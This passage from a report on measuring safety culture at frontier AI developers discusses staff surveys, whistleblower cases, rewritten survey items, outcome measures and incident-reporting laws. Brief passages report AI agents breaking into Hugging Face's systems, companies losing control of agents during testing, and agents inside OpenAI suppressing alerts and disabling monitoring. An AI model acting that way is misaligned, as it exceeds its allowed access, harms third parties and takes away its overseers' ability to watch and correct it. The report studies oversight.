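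xAI did better on its "speak-up culture", with 75 per cent. Its framework allows employees to report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. The graders wanted more detail. xAI could provide it by adding a page to the document, and its score would rise even if managers went on treating people who speak up exactly as before.

Document ratings can still show that a company has made a promise, and comparing versions can reveal that it has quietly dropped one. A missing whistleblower policy also matters, because employees then have no policy to cite if they get into trouble. In Zohar's terms, however, these ratings cover policies and some procedures, while a climate survey also covers practices. Two companies with identical frameworks would get the same rating even if one thanked the engineer who stopped a launch and the other moved her to a worse job.

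The Future of Life Institute's index has a wider scope, but its questionnaire goes to the companies rather than their staff, so the companies give official answers. As with the review of BP's policies after the Macondo blowout, good answers would not show that anyone follows the policies.

### Surveys of staff

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a validated safety climate survey of its staff. Some may run one privately, and the EU code gives them a reason to. But outsiders cannot check a private survey's questions, see whether members of the same team gave similar answers, or compare the scores with later incidents.

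AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, worked with Coventry University to design the closest thing to an independent survey. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover whether staff know which concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and which channels exist for disclosing them.

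These subjects match much of what surveys should cover under the EU code, but they leave out other important parts of safety climate, such as whether managers put safety first when a deadline is close. This gap seems serious, because management commitment was among the best predictors of later injuries in the pooled injury studies.

Coventry's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. That approval is mainly meant to protect participants. It does not show that the questions measure what AIWI intends, or that the answers are related to later outcomes.

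An anonymous online survey also has to keep out impostors. AIWI plans to do this in four ways:

- It recruits through routes that give some indication of who people are and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form.
- It includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer.
- It removes sets of answers that conflict in ways that suggest bad faith.

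These checks should stop most casual pranksters but would work less well against a former employee with a grudge, who could easily answer the insider questions. Removing conflicting answers could also exclude honest employees, since someone might trust her own manager and distrust the company's leadership. AIWI would need to set its rules for removing answers before looking at the results, so that nobody could suspect it of keeping the answers it liked.

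AIWI's privacy promises are not entirely consistent. It advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The monitoring may be harmless, and AIWI says it does not track IP addresses. But a security engineer at an AI company is likely to notice the contradiction and close the page.

Every question in the AIWI survey is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. This probably encourages nervous people to take part, but it makes group scores much harder to calculate. Researchers need to know respondents' teams to measure agreement within teams, and their employers to compare companies. AIWI does not intend to rank companies and tells staff so, which gives them less reason to exaggerate in either direction.

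The people who answer may also be unrepresentative of staff. If 10 per cent of staff have a serious complaint and are five times as likely as their colleagues to take the survey, they would make up about 36 per cent of respondents. Staff with serious complaints could equally be underrepresented, if the most frightened employees avoid anything connected with whistleblowing.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results should be most useful for learning what stops people from speaking up. If dozens of verified employees describe the same obstacle, it almost certainly exists somewhere, but it would be much harder to establish how common it is and at which companies it occurs.

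Of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan, a marketing agency, 82 per cent had stayed silent about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern that felt professionally risky to raise in an internal meeting. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports this as silence on safety concerns, but the figure also includes people who kept quiet only about other problems, such as an exaggerated sales demonstration. The share who had stayed silent about safety could therefore be anything from almost none to 82 per cent.

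"AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers, and the figure could depend heavily on how the agency found its respondents. It is evidence only that some people who work on AI say they have kept quiet about something.

Of those asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent cited a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent a fear of losing equity. The American plumbers who hid their injuries gave similar reasons. A proper survey could reasonably test for both fears, but its results can't be predicted from these percentages.

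### Resignations, dismissals and anonymous sources

Much of the public evidence about safety culture at AI developers comes from current and former employees. They can describe particular decisions in detail that a survey score leaves out. But people who resign in protest or contact a journalist are not typical of their colleagues, so a dozen such accounts cannot show what most staff think.

A lack of public complaints is just as hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements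 kept them from voicing their concerns. A company that uses such agreements could have many unhappy former employees but hardly any public critics, much as injuries were missing from the logs of contractors with a poor safety climate.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, unusually, could compare it with another AI company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

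Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure. He also said more senior employees are more worried.

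These posts confirm that some senior staff consider the technology extremely dangerous, which is a judgement about the hazard. They also show that two team leaders were willing to contradict a comfortable public image under their own names. That is only a mildly good sign about speaking up at Anthropic, because a well-known researcher can find another job more easily than a new engineer can. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is also evidence about opinion, but it doesn't show how a manager would respond if one of the signers asked for another week of tests.

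A safety culture usually requires people to agree about what is dangerous, and AI researchers often do not. But if Coxon is right about Anthropic, agreement is not enough, because staff can share a fear and still feel that competition leaves them no choice. Such a company would score high on a survey with questions only about whether colleagues take the risks seriously.

AI developers also lack some of the usual means of building a safety culture. Airlines and hospitals reinforce theirs with checklists and drills for hazards that staff know well. The worst risks from AI are rare or have never occurred, so there is less to practise. Many researchers come from academic fields where few people think of their work as dangerous, or from start-ups that reward speed. Developers can partly make up for this by searching for new hazards, for example by paying people to attack their models, but the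 search will become a habit only if teams care about the results.

Dismissals are harder to interpret than resignations because the company and the employee disagree about the facts. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the accusation.

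OpenAI fired three more safety researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, reports that the company accused them of breaking its procedures for handling sensitive information. The researchers say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The two articles are not independent accounts, because Koch helped to write both, and he and his co-authors on the second support AI whistleblowers.

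Outsiders cannot tell who is right about either case, but the dismissals may still have affected the safety climate. If OpenAI's remaining engineers believe the company fired people for talking to evaluators, they may talk to evaluators less, even if the belief is false. Surveys before and after the dismissals could have measured that change.

Emails written before an incident are better evidence than recollections afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns staff raised months earlier. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had asked for faster model testing, which was then done without adequate security checks.

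This is the closest public evidence to the accident investigations at refineries and on oil rigs, and hindsight affects it in the same way. OpenAI may have acted on many other warnings, which would not have made the news. A fair test would take every security concern staff raised over, say, six months and count how many led to a change.

The widest set of interviews is in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article that draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

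The fear about profits is the closest of these claims to safety climate, because it concerns which goal a company puts first when two conflict. The belief that a model is too dangerous to release is about the model, and employees at a very careful company might hold it more often because they would have tested the model more thoroughly. Two dozen sources at two companies are enough to establish that some insiders have these worries, but not whether the worries are more common at OpenAI or at Anthropic, or whether they are growing.

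In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work, and might hold back again even at a cost. Nolan also reports that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission.

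A delay that costs a company money is stronger evidence of its priorities than a sentence in its safety framework, but companies choose which delays to mention. Employees are better placed to know how often someone asked for more time and was refused, and whether that person would ask again.

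## Rewriting the questions for a frontier AI lab

A developer that wants to know how its managers treat people who ask for more time could use an existing questionnaire or write its own. General questionnaires, such as NOSACQ-50, have questions that suit almost any workplace. Industry-specific ones refer to the hazards and routines of a single trade. A survey for truck drivers, for example, asks whether management cares more about on-time delivery than about driver safety.

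### General or industry-specific questions

Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst pooled 120 samples covering 81,213 people to find out which kind predicts better (*Safety climate and safety outcomes*, 2018). The table gives the correlations between individual workers' climate scores and four outcomes, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Outcome | Industry-specific scales | General scales |
|---|---|---|
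| Safe behaviour | 0.53 (24) | 0.47 (62) |
| Perceived risk | −0.51 (4) | −0.38 (16) |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.10 (11) | −0.17 (36) |
| Other adverse events, such as errors and near misses | −0.09 (9) | −0.32 (13) |

Industry-specific scales correlated slightly more strongly with safety behaviour, and general scales correlated more strongly with adverse events. The difference for accidents and injuries was not significant once Jiang and colleagues allowed for how dangerous each industry was and whether the accidents came before or after the survey. They suggest that questions work best for outcomes that are about as specific as the questions are. Working safely involves different things in a dental practice and a paper mill, while a broken bone is the same injury in both.

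The stronger link between specific scales and perceived risk may be a fault. A question that names a hazard reminds people how dangerous their job is, so their answers may partly measure the danger, the contamination Beus and colleagues warned about. The comparison is also rough, because different studies used different scales in different workplaces, and Jiang and colleagues counted a scale as industry-specific if it gave any hint of the industry.

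Keiser and Payne (2017), in *Safety Climate Measurement*, made a fairer comparison by giving general and specific questions to the same 746 members of research laboratories at an American university. They took nine general items and wrote five specific versions by adding examples. One item asks whether anyone checks the lab's equipment for faults. The examples added for animal laboratories included centrifuges and cages, and those for computer laboratories included wiring, stepladders and microwaves.

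The examples made little difference in laboratories that worked with animals, microbes, chemicals or machinery, but they helped in computer laboratories. There, the correlation between climate and safety knowledge rose from 0.41 to 0.63, and the correlation between climate and injuries strengthened from −0.30 to −0.53. Keiser and Payne think that chemists already know their hazards, whereas people who work at computers are unsure what a question about safety refers to. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for it is weak because only 61 people worked in computer laboratories, they reported their own injuries, and presumably few had any.

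An AI developer's workplace resembles a computer laboratory, with people at desks and few physical hazards. If Keiser and Payne are right, specific examples should help more there than in a refinery. They should also help more for an engineer who maintains the billing system than for someone whose job is to attack models, because the engineer may spend less time thinking about the models' dangers.

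Most general scales are also written for workplaces where the worker is the one at risk. This limits their use at an AI developer, and neither study could examine that limitation. The cross-industry scale by Beus and colleagues includes an item on whether the supervisor "places a strong emphasis on workplace safety", which an AI engineer could reasonably answer with office ergonomics in mind. Replacing "workplace safety" with "AI safety" would change the subject of the question, so even a general scale would need new testing.

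The best choice is probably to mix existing questions with new ones. Beus and colleagues offer an eight-item version of their 30-item scale, and its group scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the full scale. A developer could adapt those eight items and add perhaps 15 questions of its own about models, tests and releases.

### Whether a question means the same thing to everyone

A developer will want to compare its teams, and a regulator will want to compare developers. Both comparisons assume measurement equivalence, meaning that people with the same safety climate give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Researchers test this by adding a term to the factor model:

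answer = intercept + loading × climate + remainder

Before comparing groups, analysts check first that the items form the same factors in every group, then that the loadings are equal, and finally that the intercepts are too. Suppose that researchers and managers at one company work in the same climate, which scores 3, and that a question has a loading of 0.8 for both. If the intercept is 1.0 for researchers and 1.4 for managers, the researchers will average 3.4 and the managers 3.8. The gap of 0.4 would not reflect a difference in safety climate. Managers might give higher ratings simply because the question is about them.

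Xu, Payne and Bergman (2018), in *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines*, found this problem in a multinational chemical company. They analysed seven questions that 8,790 people had answered at 76 sites in 19 countries. Scores were comparable between employees and contractors, but not between managers, supervisors and other staff, between manufacturing plants and research laboratories, between languages, or between countries with different national cultures. The company had removed one question, about process safety in audits, from the laboratory version because it considered the question irrelevant there.

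Two other studies were more encouraging. *Measurement equivalence and mean comparisons of a safety climate measure* (Cigularov, Adams and colleagues, 2013) compared 4,725 workers from ten trades on one American construction project and found that carpenters, electricians and painters understood the questions in much the same way. *External validity of a generic safety climate scale for lone workers* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2014) found fairly strong equivalence for a 12-item scale across 11 trucking, electricity and cable television companies.

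Part of the disagreement comes from the standard each team used. Xu and colleagues relied heavily on significance tests, which pick up very small differences in a sample of thousands. Cigularov and colleagues instead looked at how much worse the model fitted when they forced the trades to be equal. The comparative fit index fell only from 0.950 to 0.947. The ten trades would almost certainly have failed a significance test too. But sample size doesn't fully explain the chemical company's results, because three other measures of fit also got worse when Xu and colleagues forced the intercepts to be equal across job levels, workplaces or languages.

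The construction workers all did manual work on the same project, while the chemical company's managers and laboratory staff had quite different jobs from its plant operators. An AI developer is more like the chemical company because it employs researchers, security engineers, lawyers and salespeople. The question "My team completes its safety tests" hardly applies to the last two. Until someone has tested the questions across these groups, a company should not rank the groups against each other. Xu and colleagues suggest setting a separate standard for each group instead. A company could also compare each team's scores with its earlier ones, provided the questions still mean the same thing.

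### What "safety" refers to

At an AI developer, "safety" could mean at least five things: preventing injuries at work, stopping people from misusing a model, keeping control of the model, protecting it from theft, and avoiding harm to ordinary users. If a survey doesn't define the word, each respondent will choose their own meaning.

Suppose a team of six protects its models well against theft but rarely tests whether they follow instructions. Three members think of security and answer 5, and three think of control and answer 2. The variance is 2.7, which is more than random answering would produce on a five-point scale, so the team appears to disagree completely. If the survey had asked about the two hazards separately, all six might have answered 5 on security and 2 on control, and the company would have learned that the problem was in control.

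Meat processing has a simpler version of this difficulty, because knives can injure a plant's workers and bacteria can make its customers ill. Casey, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Development of industry-specific safety climate scales*, wrote a survey about worker safety in Australian meat plants and distinguished it from earlier surveys of Belgian meat businesses, which covered food hygiene. The surveys shared some themes, such as management commitment and communication, but the hazards and the people at risk were different.

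Casey and colleagues also asked 106 workers at one company about protection from COVID-19. Those scores correlated at 0.70 with scores on the main survey, so the two shared about half their variation. The COVID scores correlated slightly more strongly than the main survey scores with how conscientiously workers said they followed the COVID rules (0.46 against 0.37), though a difference that small could be chance. A company that handles one danger well will often handle another well too, but not reliably enough for one score to measure both.

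An AI developer could cover workplace injuries in an ordinary workplace survey and begin a separate AI safety survey with a definition, such as "In this survey, safety means preventing serious harm that our models could cause, including harm from misuse, theft or loss of control." Most questions could use this broad meaning. The survey could then repeat two or three of the most important questions for each hazard by name, which would add about ten questions. Few engineers would finish the survey if it repeated every question four times.

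The company could instead take its definition from its published safety framework. Staff could then refer to it when answering, but frameworks differ, so a score of 4 at one developer might reflect dangers that another developer's framework leaves out.

### Whom a question is about

Survey questions also have to be about the right people. Beus and colleagues wanted every item to describe the work group, so they removed items about the individual, such as "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts". Before showing people any safety questions, they asked how many colleagues reported to the same supervisor, so that everyone had the group in mind.

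Asking about "management" works well where each crew has one foreman. A researcher at an AI developer may report to one person, take technical direction from another and work on a model whose release date a third person sets. "Management" could mean any of them. The construction survey avoided this ambiguity by naming the general contractor in some questions and the foreman in others.

At an AI developer, questions about release dates should refer to the company, because team leads usually cannot change those dates. Questions about what happens when someone raises a problem should refer to the team lead, and questions about skipped tests should refer to colleagues. On the Deepwater Horizon, one combined score would have hidden how little influence the crew had over head office.

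Asking about colleagues also lets people report violations without admitting their own. Cigularov and colleagues asked construction workers whether they sometimes ignored safety rules to stay on schedule. An engineer who doubts that the survey is anonymous may deny doing this herself but say that her team does.

### Going through the dimensions

Questions about management commitment carry over to an AI lab, and the survey should include several because management commitment was among the best predictors of later injuries in the pooled studies. They should cover things staff can see, since questions about visible conditions worked best at the chemical manufacturer's 62 sites. For example, an engineer may know whether executives discussed the test results before the last launch, but she cannot know whether the chief executive cares about safety.

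Questions about the priority of safety over speed need little change beyond replacing production schedules with release dates. Morrow, Marmet and Barnes-Farrell (2009), in *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, surveyed 421 railway maintenance workers about management, co-workers and the tension between working safely and getting the job done. Of the three, that tension had the strongest link with how safely the workers said they behaved. None of the 30 items in the cross-industry scale covers conflicts between safety and deadlines, so a developer that only adapted that scale would miss the subject its staff complain about most in public.

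Questions about communication also apply to AI labs, but they need to cover different information. A foreman passes on established rules, whereas an AI team needs to hear the latest test results. Some low scores may be hard to interpret because a company may restrict those results for security reasons.

The questions about training need rewriting. Training, equipment and rewards were the three dimensions most closely related to recorded incidents at the petrochemical company that Beus and colleagues studied. But a course can cover only known hazards, and AI developers are still discovering theirs. It makes more sense to ask people whether they would recognise a worrying result and know what to do about it than whether they have had enough training.

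Questions about procedures also need rewriting. Most are written on the assumption that good rules exist, and measure whether people follow them. *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations* argues that existing surveys are a poor fit for companies with long-established safety systems. AI developers have the opposite problem, because their procedures are new and sometimes change between models. A useful question would be whether the team updates its tests when the model gains new abilities.

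How an organization responds to errors is also relevant at an AI lab, and the survey needs at least two questions about it. One should cover reporting a problem with a model and the other admitting one's own mistake, because people may feel safe doing the first but not the second.

Questions about the power to stop work need the most thought. The closest model is the meat-processing item "Management allows workers to stop the production line at any time without penalty". It fit less well with the other questions on management's priorities than they fit with each other. At the chemical manufacturer, answers to a similar question were almost unrelated to incidents, perhaps because few operators had ever needed to shut anything down. An AI developer should therefore ask what happened the last time someone tried to delay a release or pause a training run. It should also offer the answer "I have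 not seen this happen", so that people do not guess.

A survey for an AI lab can drop the questions about protective gear, machine guards and how dangerous the work is. Questions about staffing belong in a separate block. The idea behind the housekeeping questions is worth keeping, because housekeeping was the best predictor at the 62 chemical sites. The nearest equivalent to a tidy plant might be a team that repairs its broken tests and answers its alerts.

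The table shows how some existing ideas might look after rewriting. The drafts are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

| Idea in an existing survey | Source | Draft item for an AI developer | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers consider safety when setting production schedules | Xu and colleagues | When a required safety test is unfinished, the company moves the release date. | Company |
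| The foreman stops unsafe work despite a deadline | Cigularov and colleagues | My team lead pauses work on a model when someone finds a serious safety problem. | Team lead |
| Workers ignore a rule to stay on schedule | Cigularov and colleagues | People on my team skip required safety tests when we are behind schedule. | Colleagues |
| The supervisor explains changes that affect safety | Beus and colleagues | My team lead tells us what safety tests found on the models we work on. | Team lead |
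| Someone checks equipment for faults | Beus and colleagues | My team promptly repairs safety tests that stop working. | Colleagues |
| Management looks for causes after an accident, not culprits | NOSACQ-50 | When someone admits a mistake that affected safety, my team lead looks for the cause. | Team lead |
| Workers can stop the line without penalty | Casey and colleagues | The company supports people who delay a release because of a safety concern. | Company |
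| The supervisor praises safe work | Beus and colleagues | Finding a serious flaw in a model helps a person's chances of promotion. | Company |
| The supervisor values ideas for improving safety | Beus and colleagues | When someone identifies a new danger, the company develops a test for it. | Company |

Even the first draft item is ambiguous, because a company that moves the date for some tests and not others could get a 2 or a 4, depending on the respondent's temperament. One remedy is to have respondents choose from descriptions, as Probst and colleagues did in the S-CAT. At the bottom of the scale, the company would release the model on time and abandon the test. In the middle, it would release on time and finish the test afterwards. At the top, it would wait for the result. Two engineers who watched the same launch should find it easier to agree on a description than on a numerical rating.

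### Staff who disagree about the risks

Some people at AI developers believe that their work could kill everyone, and others think this is fantasy. A safety climate survey needs questions that both groups would answer the same way about the same event. The statement "The company does enough safety testing" doesn't meet this requirement, because the worried researcher will disagree and the sceptic will agree, even if they know the same facts. "The company moves the release date when a required test is unfinished" is better, because a sceptic who considers the test a waste of time can still report accurately whether the date moves.

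Beus and colleagues removed questions about personal beliefs for a similar reason. The survey could still include two or three questions on how serious people think the dangers are, provided the company scores them separately. Researchers could then check whether worried and unworried members of the same team describe its practices differently. If they do, the questions need more work. Some relationship between worry and climate scores will probably remain, since Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between climate and perceived risk across 20 pooled samples, and people may worry more because they have seen their managers ignore problems.

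A company that requires few tests can easily score well on items about "required" tests, so the last item in the table asks whether the company develops new tests. A sceptic and a worried colleague may disagree about what counts as a new danger, so this item will never be as neutral as the one on release dates.

### Psychological safety

Many companies already survey psychological safety, which sounds similar to safety climate. The concept comes from the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson and means the belief that one can ask questions, seek help and admit mistakes without suffering for it. "Safety" here refers to the speaker's comfort and reputation. A typical item is "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas."

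Psychological safety and safety climate overlap, because people who are afraid to speak will not report hazards. But a team can have high psychological safety and a poor safety climate. Its members might freely suggest skipping a test, and the team lead might thank them for the idea. The reverse is also possible, since a stern manager may make people nervous in meetings but never release a model before the tests are complete.

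In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a consulting firm and found that those with more psychological safety were more likely to use AI tools, though not to use them more often or to have used them for longer. They interpret this as people feeling free to experiment. Experimenting with an unfamiliar tool is mostly harmless in a consultancy, but at an AI developer the same confidence could lead someone to give a half-tested agent access to the company's systems.

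The EU code's example survey, on whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, could measure safety climate or psychological safety, depending on its questions. Questions about how managers respond to concerns about dangerous models measure safety climate. If the questions cover only whether people feel comfortable speaking up, a friendly team will score well however it handles safety. A developer should include a short psychological safety scale alongside its climate questions, so that researchers can see whether the answers differ.

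### From interviews to a pilot

The meat-processing survey is a useful model because Casey and colleagues documented each stage and the whole project was small. They read earlier research, then interviewed five government safety inspectors with experience of the industry and held a focus group with ten people from it. They asked simple questions, such as what a supervisor does that shows how much he cares about safety, and which pressures at work compete with it. The team wrote 59 draft items from the answers and eventually kept 15.

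An AI developer could ask its staff almost the same questions. AI has no comparable inspectorate, so the developer would have to replace the inspectors, perhaps with outside evaluators and former employees. The meat-processing focus group was open to workers, supervisors and managers together. At an AI developer, private interviews run by outsiders would be better, because the most useful stories may be about a manager in the same group. Casey and colleagues cite research suggesting that 6 to 12 interviews usually reveal most of the themes. A developer would need about that many for each main type of job.

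Experts should then rate the draft items. Beus and colleagues asked 11 safety researchers to sort their 30 items under seven headings, and they chose the intended heading 83 per cent of the time. Most of the mistakes involved items that could also have described leaders' commitment. For an AI survey, half of the raters should know about safety climate, so that they will spot badly constructed questions. The other half should know about building models, because they will notice when questions describe things that don't happen at a lab.

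The meat-processing survey shows why this stage should be strict. Senior researchers reviewed its 15 items, but one is "production facilities are designed so product flows smoothly", and another is about building workers' production skills. Neither mentions safety. Among the 106 workers, survey scores correlated more strongly with emotional exhaustion (−0.62) than with following safety rules (0.48) or taking the initiative on safety (0.53). The survey may therefore have measured how pleasant the plant was to work in at least as well as it measured safety climate.

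The next step is cognitive testing, in which people explain aloud what they think each question means and how they chose an answer. Casey and colleagues do not describe doing this, but an AI developer should. "Release" could mean a public launch or the first use of a model inside the company, and "safety test" could mean a week of attacks by specialists or an automatic check that takes a minute. The interviews should include people whose first language is not English. Two groups can read a question differently and still have the same average score, so Casey and colleagues should not have concluded from similar averages that workers born overseas understood the questions in the same way as others.

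The last stage is a pilot. Casey and colleagues tried their items on two online panels, with 136 and 244 manufacturing workers from several countries, and then at four sites of an Australian meat company. In the second panel, the new survey as a whole explained no more of the variation in safe behaviour than a short general one did. At the meat company, it explained another 14 per cent of the variation in following safety rules and 19 per cent in taking the initiative. Casey and colleagues had improved the items slightly in between, and the company's workers may have answered more carefully, but they also worked in the industry that the questions described.

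An online panel of software engineers would be cheap and could show which AI questions people misread or leave blank. But very few of the engineers would have seen a company decide whether to delay a frontier model, so researchers would need a developer's permission to run the main pilot among its staff.

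## Testing the adapted survey and getting honest answers

A pilot can show that engineers understand the questions and that members of a team give similar answers. To find out whether the scores predict anything, researchers also need people who have not seen the scores to record what each team does after the survey.

### What to count

A good outcome measure is hard to fake, and it counts events that have some connection with serious harm and happen often enough for teams to differ. No candidate does well on all three criteria. The frequencies in the table are rough guesses because no frontier developer appears to publish these counts by team.

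| Outcome | Likely frequency | Connection with serious harm | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened safety tests | Several opportunities per model | Indirect | Declaring a test unnecessary |
| Overdue fixes | Weekly | Depends on the fault | Moving the deadline, or marking a fault as fixed when it isn't |
| Security lapses, such as access that outlasts a person's job | Weekly, if software scans for them | Moderate | Difficult if one scan covers every team |
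| Departures from the company's safety framework | A few a year | Moderate | Rewriting the framework or reading it loosely |
| Near misses | Perhaps monthly | Close | Not reporting them |
| Serious incidents that companies must report by law | Very rare | Direct | Arguing that an event falls below the legal threshold |

Skipped tests are probably the best main outcome, provided the company decides in advance which tests are due. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a schedule that would make this possible. Developers would run a light test each time a model's effective computing power doubles, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools. A full assessment would come before release. Researchers could then calculate:

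completion rate = tests finished in full and on time ÷ tests due

If a model goes through five doublings and two stages of later training and gains three new tools, its team must run ten light tests and one full assessment. A team that finishes nine of these 11 has a completion rate of 82 per cent. A rate is fairer than a count of missed tests because teams with more dangerous models have to run more tests. Computer logs can confirm that a test ran, but the company should also record each test's planned size. Otherwise, a team could run 50 tasks instead of 500 and call the test complete.

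Overdue fixes are the closest match to prompt correction of problems, one of the two survey topics that were related to incidents at the 62 chemical sites. An outsider could check a random sample of closed faults to see whether anyone had repaired them.

Departures from a framework are hard to count. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, but the group found no tiers for the next three releases. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and it had assessed the models under a different internal framework. A scorer could count 12 missing tiers or three releases without tiers, and OpenAI would presumably count no departures. OpenAI also seems to have decided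 how to assess the models at the company level, so the count could not help researchers distinguish one team from another.

Near misses have the same problem as voluntary reports in hospitals, because honest teams record more of them. Public disclosures may also be incomplete. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls them "cyber incidents", which may not mean the same thing. If the allegation is right and the two counts use the same definition, a researcher who relied on public disclosures would miss about two-thirds of the events.

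Even automatic records can be incomplete at an AI developer. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Because AI models, unlike refinery valves, may be able to alter logs, researchers should prefer logs that the models under test cannot change.

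### Which incidents the law will bring to light

California's reporting duties come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York's come from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster compares the two in its guide, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table also includes the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

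| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
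| What others learn | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No regular public report of incidents |

California's threshold is very high. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is one of four things:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's internal parameters, without permission, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
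- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

According to a complaint described by Xinhua, about 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days. California said the attack did not meet its reporting threshold, Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If an attack this large doesn't count, most developers will report nothing in most years, and researchers will have no differences in incident reports for a survey to predict. The EU code would probably have covered the attack, since its five-day reporting deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

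Outsiders will learn little even about the incidents that companies report, because both states exempt the reports from public disclosure. Outsiders cannot tell from California's yearly total whether the incidents happened at one company or several. Officials could compare a company's incidents with its survey scores, but they would not normally know which team was responsible.

Other records are more useful. Companies that follow the EU code must review at least once a year whether they kept to their own frameworks, including each departure and the reason for it. When they report a serious incident, they must also include any relevant patterns in near misses. California law requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for certain staff and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done. A developer could use those records to measure how long concerns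 wait for a decision. A long wait is harder to misread than a large number of concerns, which can be a sign that staff are speaking honestly.

That channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices a skipped test but has no such duties may not qualify, so the survey should include people outside the safety teams.

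The reporting rules may become more useful for testing the survey. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the July attack. *S. 8828* (New York State Senate) lets the state's new office consider further reporting requirements. For now, a serious test of the survey depends on companies' internal records.

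### How many teams the test needs

Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship of the expected size. For a correlation *r*, they need about this many independent units:

n = (2.80 ÷ arctanh(r))² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real correlation. The arctanh function stretches the correlation scale so that sampling errors are about equally large everywhere on it. For the pooled correlation between group climate and later injuries, arctanh(0.24) is 0.245, which gives a required sample size of about 134.

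| Size of correlation | Where it comes from | Independent units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Group climate and injuries, Christian and colleagues | 49 |
| 0.24 | Group climate and later injuries, Beus and colleagues | 134 |
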